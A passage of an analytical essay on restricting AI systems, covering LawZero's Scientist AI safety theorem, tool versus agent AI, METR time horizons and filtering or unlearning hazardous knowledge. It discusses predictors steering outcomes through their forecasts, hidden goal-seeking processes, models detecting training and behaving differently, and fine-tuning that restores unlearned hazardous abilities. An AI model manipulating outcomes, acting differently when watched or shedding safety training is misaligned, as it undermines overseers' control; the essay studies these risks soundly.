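Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will move up, the number moves up with exactly that probability, so any forecast in this range is accurate. The predictor could therefore steer the number to +10 without losing accuracy by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

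A mirror-image predictor could steer the number to −10 just as accurately, so consequence-invariant training does not favour either predictor. A predictor that is itself invariant must publish 50% at 0, and any pull it exerts at +5 must be matched by an opposite pull at −5, so it cannot steer the number to +10 from every starting point. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a harmful outcome has, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat that they do not analyse.

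### The safety theorem

Training begins with random weights and ends with one of an enormous number of possible predictors. Even if nothing rewards dangerous behaviour, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of this.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. This threshold applies to the whole period of use, whereas the guardrail's limit of 0.1 in the example applies to a single answer. The definition uses probabilities from the ideal posterior, so it covers only dangers that the data can reveal.

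Bengio and colleagues then group predictors with similar training error into "loss bands". Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the limit is 1 and the theorem offers no protection. The proof is a few lines long because it just averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that R and C are small.

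In the 2025 talk, Bengio explained why R should be small by comparing a dangerous predictor to a Go player who wins by choosing moves at random. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Serious harm would similarly require many errors that fit together.

The 2026 paper applies this to a mental-health chatbot whose replies must pass the guardrail. Severely harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful replies to each, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

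Rarity alone is not enough, as Go also illustrates. Go programs easily find winning moves that a random player would miss, because training rewards them for winning. The argument therefore also requires C to be small. Bengio and colleagues reason that consequence-invariant training offers no reward for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that training does respond to.

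### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on the errors being independent, and Bengio and colleagues present it only as an illustration. A single network gives all the answers, so its errors often have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors underestimate the harm of warm, flattering replies. Those predictors might approve all 10,000 harmful replies, in which case the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%.

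An appendix to the paper considers the case where errors are spread evenly over all the questions a predictor can answer. If there are a billion independent questions and 10,000 matter for a certain harm, then on average only a hundred-thousandth of the total squared error falls on those 10,000. Predictors with, say, 1% of their error there would be extremely rare. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result can fail if a predictor can easily make the dangerous errors without much effect on its training error.

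Their main reply is that training has to include enough questions about harm. A predictor that often misjudges harm would then have a higher training error, and training would push it to improve. This should help with common mistakes, such as the one about flattery, but less with situations the training questions seldom cover.

Nobody has measured R or C, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the claim would remain unproven if the search found none.

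R is also hard to measure at low levels of error. It describes networks with random weights, and practically none of those predict as well as a trained network, so generating random networks and checking them isn't enough. The paper suggests borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare states.

The announcement of the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That conclusion is too strong because the theorem depends on two unmeasured quantities. The announcement also says that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

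A simpler result in the paper does not use either quantity. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it is safe if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Real training always stops short of that limit, and the theorem is meant to cover the predictors that training produces along the way.

### Assumptions and exclusions

All of this relies on the software that sorts claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this software but do not provide an algorithm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that a small percentage of errors among the facts would not make much difference. That is plausible if the errors are random, but if the software consistently recorded drug companies' own reports as direct measurements, the predictor would be biased in the companies' favour.

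The argument also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards a harmful result, and that a perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee the second assumption. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of a particular harm by up to 0.1, the system could release 50 answers that each raise them by 0.09. If these increases add up, the total is 4.5, which multiplies the odds of that harm by about 90. Bengio and colleagues mention a shared risk budget as a possible solution and leave the details to future work.

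They exclude several kinds of harm altogether:

- deliberate misuse by people
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- agents built on top of the predictor
- adversarial questions written to defeat the guardrail
- interactions between several predictors

The theorem excludes honest mistakes, which matters a great deal in practice. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, the predictor may help someone make it, yet that predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem. The theorem also excludes misuse, so it does not cover LawZero's own toxin example. The guardrail might well stop that user, but anyone who controls the system can remove the guardrail.

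Someone also has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues define it in ordinary language, so that the predictor can consider several meanings and the guardrail can apply more caution when they differ. They concede that a definition able to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem. Their definition doesn't have to be that strong, because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding the harm as defined, so it has no incentive to look for loopholes.

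### Should a predictor know about itself?

A predictor whose answers change events has to account for its own influence to answer accurately. An earlier proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019), tried to avoid this with an oracle that models the world without any concept of "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, but it would not conclude that it was that project. It would have no reason to manipulate anyone, because it would not know that it could affect anything.

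To get a cure for cancer, people would ask the oracle for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then try the treatment it describes. If the oracle became famous, its next scenario might be that scientists in Mexico ask their own oracle for a cure. Byrnes therefore suggested asking what a group with no access to AI oracles would discover, an approach similar to the counterfactual oracle.

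Byrnes presented this as brainstorming and soon corrected parts of it. For example, Byrnes first thought that a program would have no self-knowledge if it searched all computable models for the one that best predicts the internet, then accepted that the model it found might have some. A commenter pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy may produce unintended self-knowledge. The commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would have it.

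Bengio and colleagues let the predictor know about its influence and instead make sure that training never rewards it for using that influence. The predictor learns to answer questions such as "what would happen if the system published a forecast of 60%?" The scaffold then looks for a self-fulfilling forecast, one for which

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet this condition. The scaffold chooses among them by an explicit rule. If the rule is to pick the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, the scaffold publishes 10%, and the bank probably survives. If no forecast meets the condition, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest to meeting it.

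This is more practical than Byrnes's proposal because engineers can read a training program to see what it rewards, but they can't reliably check what a network knows about itself. The system still influences what happens to the bank, but its designers have moved that decision out of the network and into a written rule that other people can inspect and dispute.

### Objections about meaning and ability

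The predictor might learn to use factual syntax properly in mathematics but fail to do so in psychology or politics. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, could imagine the skill transferring well or not at all. Bengio replied that if it didn't transfer, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, and the guardrail would treat this uncertainty as a reason for caution.

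If "x is true" gradually came to mean "experts say x" inside the network, the predictor would also give confident answers that were wrong whenever the experts were. When asked in 2025 which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and could not completely rule it out.

The 2026 paper argues that a wrong meaning would fit the data badly, because each statement has to agree with its paraphrases, its translations and any relevant measurements. That should catch many errors, but it may not catch a predictor that takes x to mean "experts say x", since that meaning would agree with nearly all of the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume that the meanings are correct and propose testing this with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they use factual syntax.

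A network could also contain information that never appears in its answers, or a hidden process with goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that such a process could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors. This reply depends on their further argument that predictors which make those errors are rare.

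Another objection is that a system that learns only from records cannot do its own experiments, and passive observations often fit several causal explanations. Bengio answers that the records can include experiments by people and other machines, along with the results. Software around the predictor could also suggest new experiments by estimating how much each would reduce the predictor's uncertainty.

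Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary language model because it reasons explicitly about causes. Wiblin doubted this, arguing that AI companies would already be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were preoccupied with short-term competition.

Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. In response, Bengio proposes starting with a guardrail for other companies' agents, which would need less computing power than a full system, and later building agents from the predictor itself.

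### Experiments so far

In late November 2026, the publications listed on LawZero's *Research* page included one experiment, which tested ordinary language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights. While a model read a certain sentence, they either switched off some of its internal signals or added random noise to them. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when they did this.

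All the models could find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. This is a problem for safety testing, but it does not show whether a Scientist AI would be honest.

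In the April interview, Bengio described two experiments that would test this more directly. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model on the sorted data and measure whether deception falls as training continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for models trained from scratch.

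In LawZero's early attempts, most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had trained them too closely to the tests. Whatever the cause, the drop makes it harder to tell whether the new training method itself reduces a model's abilities.

By April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while Bengio estimated that a full-scale model would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of the system at scale. The planned comparisons could show whether sorting claims from facts makes a small model more honest, but they could not confirm the theorem's estimate of the risk, because failures that rare would almost certainly not appear in a handful of training runs.

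## How much usefulness does restriction cost?

Restricting an AI system protects few people if its users switch to a more useful, unrestricted one. How much usefulness the system loses depends on the task and on which functions the developer removes.

### One question, four systems

Suppose a hospital doctor is treating a severe infection in a patient who takes valproate for epilepsy. The doctor is considering meropenem, a powerful antibiotic, and wants to know whether the two drugs interact. Meropenem can lower the amount of valproate in the blood so far that the seizures return.

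A system that only ranks documents returns the official labels for both drugs, some case reports and a review article. The doctor can see who wrote each one and when, but finding the right paragraph might take ten minutes, and a doctor in a hurry may open only the first link.

A system that also quotes passages can show the label's warning at the top of the page. This saves most of the ten minutes but adds a small risk, because a quotation may stop just before something important. A doctor who reads only that valproate levels fall may raise the dose without seeing the next statement, that a higher dose may not be enough.

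A system that writes its own answers can take the patient into account. Given the medical record, it might suggest an antibiotic that doesn't interact with valproate, is suitable for the patient's weak kidneys and avoids a penicillin allergy. No retrieval system could return this advice, because nobody has published an article about this patient. But the system that writes might overlook the allergy, and its advice would sound just as convincing.

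An agent can also act on the answer by changing the prescription, ordering a blood test, checking the result the next morning and alerting the doctor if the valproate level has dropped. This saves the most time, but if the agent cancels the valproate by mistake, the patient may have a seizure before anyone notices.

For this question, the quoted passage provides most of the benefit, because the interaction is on the label. If the doctor instead asks which antibiotic suits a patient who takes five other drugs, a list of documents leaves them with nearly all the work. A hospital can also choose an option between writing and acting, in which the system prepares an order that the doctor has to sign.

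### Search results and generated answers compared

Generated answers save time, but people who use them tend to miss errors. Early evidence comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), a large randomised experiment in which people compared products using either a search tool based on a language model or a traditional search engine. Those with the language model tool finished faster. Their decisions were about as accurate when the tool was correct, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

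Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how well people catch such errors. They showed 162 people facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, and made 30% of the facts wrong. One group checked each fact against the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked most relevant, and a third read a language model's explanation.

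| What people checked against | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Out of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong. People who read explanations accepted 86.5 answers and judged 80.8 correctly, so they must have accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

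The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanations clearly made people worse at spotting wrong answers. With the retrieved paragraphs, people took about eight seconds longer and missed a third as many errors. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A model told to look for mistakes might have given more warnings.

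The evidence on learning is mixed. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), students who studied a topic with a language model wrote more accurate essays than those who used search, but the essays did not differ significantly in any other quality. A larger study by Melumad and Yun (2025) had found that people showed less depth after learning from a language model. In an earlier experiment, reported in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they were more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

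Using both kinds of system may avoid some of these problems. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to generated answers, web search or both, and tracked their eye movements. Students with only generated answers finished fastest but paid less attention to sources. Those with both spent the largest share of their viewing time on source evidence, 27.9%, and scored highest on a similar task immediately afterwards, averaging 86.99. However, the researchers had told all the students to verify their answers, which people often don't do unprompted. The students also kept their tools for the second task, so it did not test what they could do without the tools.

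*Rethinking Search* (2025) reports average scores of 78% for students who used only Google, 83% for those who used only GPT and 90% for those who used both. These averages are very weak evidence because the study had only 12 participants, and eight of them chose their tools freely, which left four people for the other three groups.

For questions that a search engine can answer, restricting a system to retrieval slows people down but probably doesn't make their answers much less accurate, and it may help them notice mistakes. These experiments provide little evidence about tasks where no document contains the answer.

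### Keeping a person in the loop

Karnofsky's tool AI would leave every action to a person. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete such tools, because relying on people slows the tools down and because agents learn better.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes a fraction h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then the whole process becomes

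1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. Suppose a treatment decision takes 20 minutes, of which the AI system needs 10 for its analysis and the doctor needs 10 to review it, so h is 0.5. If the system becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 11 minutes, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast system would leave the doctor's 10 minutes, so the total speed can at most double.

The law also explains why the pressure to remove the doctor grows as the system improves. At first, skipping the review cuts the total time from 20 minutes to 10. Once the system needs only one minute, skipping the review cuts the total from 11 minutes to one. Gwern expects companies to replace the person at that point, even if the AI is worse in other respects. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, a firm that waited for human approval would lose to its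 competitors.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

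Amdahl's law limits how fast each decision can be made, but more people can make more decisions at once. If a review takes 10 minutes, ten doctors can review 60 cases an hour, so a hospital that can afford more doctors can handle more cases. Better tools can also shorten the review. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, retrieved paragraphs cut checking time by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy.

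The delay from human review matters much less for some decisions than for others. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that speed is often critical for "tactical" actions but that quality is more important in strategic planning. A system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest it to a person, and a company choosing where to build a factory can take a day to consider the suggestion. Where speed does matter, a developer that requires human review risks losing customers unless its competitors agree to accept the same delay.

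Gwern also points out that people usually want a result more than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often prefer not to drive at all. The same commercial pressure affects systems that only rank options. YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one that also only chose videos, but used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a talk that Gwern quotes, the lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". This kind of training can reward a ranker for changing its users, and the improvement for YouTube may not have been good for them.

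### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, because some data are far more informative than others and an agent can choose which to collect.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 concentrations at which a drug damages cells, and every higher concentration also damages them. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle, halve the range each time, and find the answer in 10 tests. A system that has to learn from tests at random concentrations can identify the lowest harmful one only if the data include both that concentration and the one just below it. It needs more than 700 tests for an even chance of having both.

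For example, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to about the level of a professional. It then played against itself and became better than any person, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in the records. Gwern adds that a program trained only on human games can respond badly to a move so poor that no human would play it.

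Gwern extends the argument to almost every part of AI development. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute before it answers. Other programs can choose its training examples, or even design the network. Gwern admits that this makes systems harder to build and can greatly increase the computing power needed to train them, but expects better results in the end.

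But most of these choices happen inside a computer, so a function restriction does not rule them out. A system that may only state a probability can still decide how long to work on its estimate. AlphaGo's millions of practice games affected nothing outside the computers that ran them. A restricted system does lose the ability to do experiments in the real world. It has to ask a person to do the cell tests, and by Amdahl's law, that slower step limits how fast it can learn.

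Designs that also restrict training give up more usefulness. LawZero's training method does not let its predictor learn from the effects of its own answers, so LawZero could not have made the change that YouTube made.

### Can extra options make a system worse?

Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so it can act where acting helps and only answer where it doesn't. Mathematically, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any smaller set within it.

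Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where its actions don't help, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses while learning this.

Those assumptions leave out the harm from serious mistakes. A real agent picks the option that appears best, which may not be the best one. Suppose an agent in the hospital has 100 extra actions, all harmful in this case, and a 1% chance of mistaking each one for an improvement. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tool can still recommend a harmful action, but it cannot carry it out.

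Trial and error is also much more dangerous in a hospital than in a game of Go. An agent that learns this way might cancel a few patients' valproate before it learned not to. No hospital would consider it an improvement if acting without approval saved five minutes on each of 10,000 orders, or 833 hours in total, but one of the orders killed a patient.

The proof also depends on what "best" means. If it means the highest reward, then a news app that gets 560 clicks by making its users angry is better than one that gets 300. Gwern's proof is sound as a claim about what an ideal agent can achieve at its assigned task, but it does not show that giving a system more actions is safe. Gwern does not claim that agents are safe, and concludes that people will build them anyway.

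### Intelligence from fixed data

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argues that most of a system's intelligence comes from training it to make predictions about a fixed set of data. Barak thinks this is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. For example, Barak says that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the model behind the early version of ChatGPT, went into training it to predict the next token. This produced what Barak calls an "intelligence forklift", which a light adapter then turned into a useful chatbot.

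If this is right, a developer can bar a model from acting and still keep most of its knowledge. But the share of computation is a poor measure of usefulness, because the last 0.1% of it turned a text predictor into a product people wanted.

The example is also old. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Computers can check solutions automatically in both fields. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where nobody can quickly judge success, such as choosing a new research direction, and Barak's description may still fit those tasks better.

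### Many limited services

Drexler proposes a different way to keep the benefits of general AI. Many separate services would each do a limited task, and together they would cover everything a single general agent could do.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service takes in a text and returns a translation, which completes the task. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its translations, so a superhuman translator might know an enormous amount about the world. But if its developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would use this knowledge only to translate.

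Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that nobody could write special software for every task in a modern economy. It would take too long, and some tasks would change before programmers finished. Drexler answers that one of the services would develop new ones. When somebody needed a new function, this service would build a system for it and test it before release. The finished system would not go on modifying itself.

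This argument supports limiting each system to one task, but it gives little support to limiting every system to retrieval. A translator, for example, writes text, and Drexler's services also include agents with limited tasks. In the hospital, one service might search the literature, another might check prescriptions against the patient's record, and a third might prepare the order for the doctor to sign. Together, these services could do most of what the single agent did, though someone would have to connect them and make sure that the allergy in the record reached the service preparing the order.

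### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

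*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user's reanalysis of METR's method, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly make each time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

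A retrieval system cannot complete any of these tasks by itself. A person can use one to complete them, but METR does not measure how long that takes. A tool that proposes each action and waits for approval would lose much less usefulness. Suppose a 27-hour task takes 300 actions and a person needs one minute to approve each. Approval takes five hours, so the tool still saves the person 22 hours. However, the person has to be there throughout, so the tool can't work overnight, and they may have stopped reading carefully by the two-hundredth action.

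A success rate of one half is also too low for most purposes. METR's longest tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models did worse when METR tested their judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam's ratios imply that models reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures use a stricter standard than METR's 50% and cover messier work, so they don't contradict METR's results. They suggest, however, that agents still need frequent help with real work. If a person has to step in every ten minutes anyway, requiring their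 approval reduces an agent's usefulness less than the 27-hour figure suggests.

### A proof that no index contained

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a result that nobody could have found with a search engine. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number may factorise in more than one way. An ordinary whole number has only one factorisation into primes, but if √−5 is allowed, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5).

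Mathematicians measure how badly factorisation fails in such a system with an object called its class group. Some elements of this group give the identity, the group's equivalent of the number 1, when raised to the fifth power. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of these elements averages exactly 2 over the systems called imaginary quadratic fields. They predicted the same average when five is replaced by any other odd prime.

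The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！*, explains how little people knew about the fifth-power case. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had settled the third-power case in 1971, but for fifth powers nobody had even proved that the average stays below a fixed limit. The best result, from 2000, allowed the total over all fields up to size X to grow slightly faster than X^(5/4), whereas a fixed average requires growth in proportion to X. If X is a trillion, X^(5/4) is a thousand times X, so the known limit on the average was in the thousands, while the true value is 2.

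A search engine could have found the papers from 1971 and 2000, but not the 191-page proof, because nobody had written it yet. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. DeepMind then checked the main theorems with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof.

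Restricting the system to retrieval would therefore have prevented the result. A weaker restriction, such as confining the agents to an isolated computer, might have made almost no difference. They could still have planned, written and tested ideas there, and they had no need to send emails or spend money because a proof is a piece of text. Lean also removes most of the delay that Gwern describes, because a program checks the proof instead of a slow human reviewer.

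The result also partly supports Drexler, because Cogentic divides the work among many agents, much as Drexler's services would. But its agents all run on the same general model, an internal version of Gemini 4, whereas Drexler expected developers to build separate systems for separate tasks.

### Where retrieval is enough

Retrieval is enough when someone has already written the answer and the user can recognise it. For example, a doctor who asks whether two drugs interact needs the warning on the label. A patent examiner has to find out whether an earlier document describes the same invention, so a newly written description is no use. Retrieval also works well for checking what a generative system has written, as the experiment by Irons and colleagues shows.

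A search engine is less often enough when the answer depends on the user's own circumstances, or when the user needs a new piece of work. It can find a company's standard contract, but somebody still has to adapt the contract to the deal. With only a search engine, translators and programmers would lose most of what language models now do for them.

Many professional tasks fall in between, because the user has to read the source anyway. A lawyer who cites a judgment in court is responsible for describing it accurately, so she needs to read it even if she has a good summary. A generated answer saves her little more than the time it takes to find the judgment, which a good retrieval system would also save.

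## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a general model?

Restricting a model would sacrifice much less usefulness if developers could remove only its dangerous abilities. They have two main methods, neither of which is fully precise. Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of the training data, and unlearning changes the weights of a trained model.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train language models that had as little knowledge as possible of subjects connected with biological weapons. They used a public test called WMDP-Bio and a matching collection of 24,453 documents as a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous facts.

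Their filter had two stages. A language model first picked out key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents, and a program searched the training data for them. The program kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. A newspaper story about a flu outbreak might fail the first stage but pass the second. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

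O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search caught, more than 8% of the total. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

Measuring what the model knew about biology was harder. WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest one scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model is never shown the four answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

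The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times what models with protections added after training withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back at all.

But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred training steps could run thousands. The researchers expect that finding good training data would be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to put together.

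The team also tried teaching the models false biology, using papers that a language model had rewritten with errors. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject.

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, attackers could sometimes talk the resulting models into harmful replies more easily. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be abusive.

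### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long, mostly harmless article or keep the one dangerous paragraph in it. Models can learn from even short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In a memoir, for example, their classifier might mark only the words "insert the catheter". The training software either replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder or leaves them visible but does not train the model to predict them.

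Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. With placeholders, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

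On two sets of medical exam questions, the models with token filtering scored about as well as random guessing. One filtered model's reply to a user listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' performance in biology but did not noticeably reduce it in other subjects.

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at those involving other proteins.

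All this depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains a million dangerous ones, and the classifier flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then removes about 50 million harmless documents and still misses 50,000 dangerous ones. A stricter threshold would catch more of the dangerous documents but remove even more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but this made the models worse at everything else.

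*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to ease this trade-off. Developers reserve some of the model's weights for the dangerous subject, train the model so that its knowledge of the subject collects in those weights, and then erase them. This method is less sensitive than filtering to the classifier's mistakes. In a test on Wikipedia, it removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

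### Changing a trained model

Filtering happens before training, so a developer who discovers a new danger afterwards would have to retrain the model. Unlearning works on a finished model. In a method called RMU, the developer collects some text for the model to forget and some for it to retain. Further training pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern when it processes the text to forget, and keeps them mostly unchanged when it processes the text to retain. A similar method, circuit breaking, steers the signals for harmful text away from their original direction.

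Circuit breaking works about as well as filtering until somebody tampers with the model. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version that didn't show the answer options. Both methods did little damage to general ability.

But unlearning is easy to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. A company could therefore undo the protection by accident while adapting a downloaded model to its own documents. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation that later training rarely changes a model's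 underlying abilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top.

Rathi and Radford compared how much medical text different models had to be retrained on to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, while a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for the same kind of document filtering, but the two teams used different measures and compared filtering with different unlearning methods. Filtering's advantage also grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's tests, so the larger models that O'Brien and colleagues used may explain some of the difference.

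They also found, less encouragingly, that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, whatever the method.

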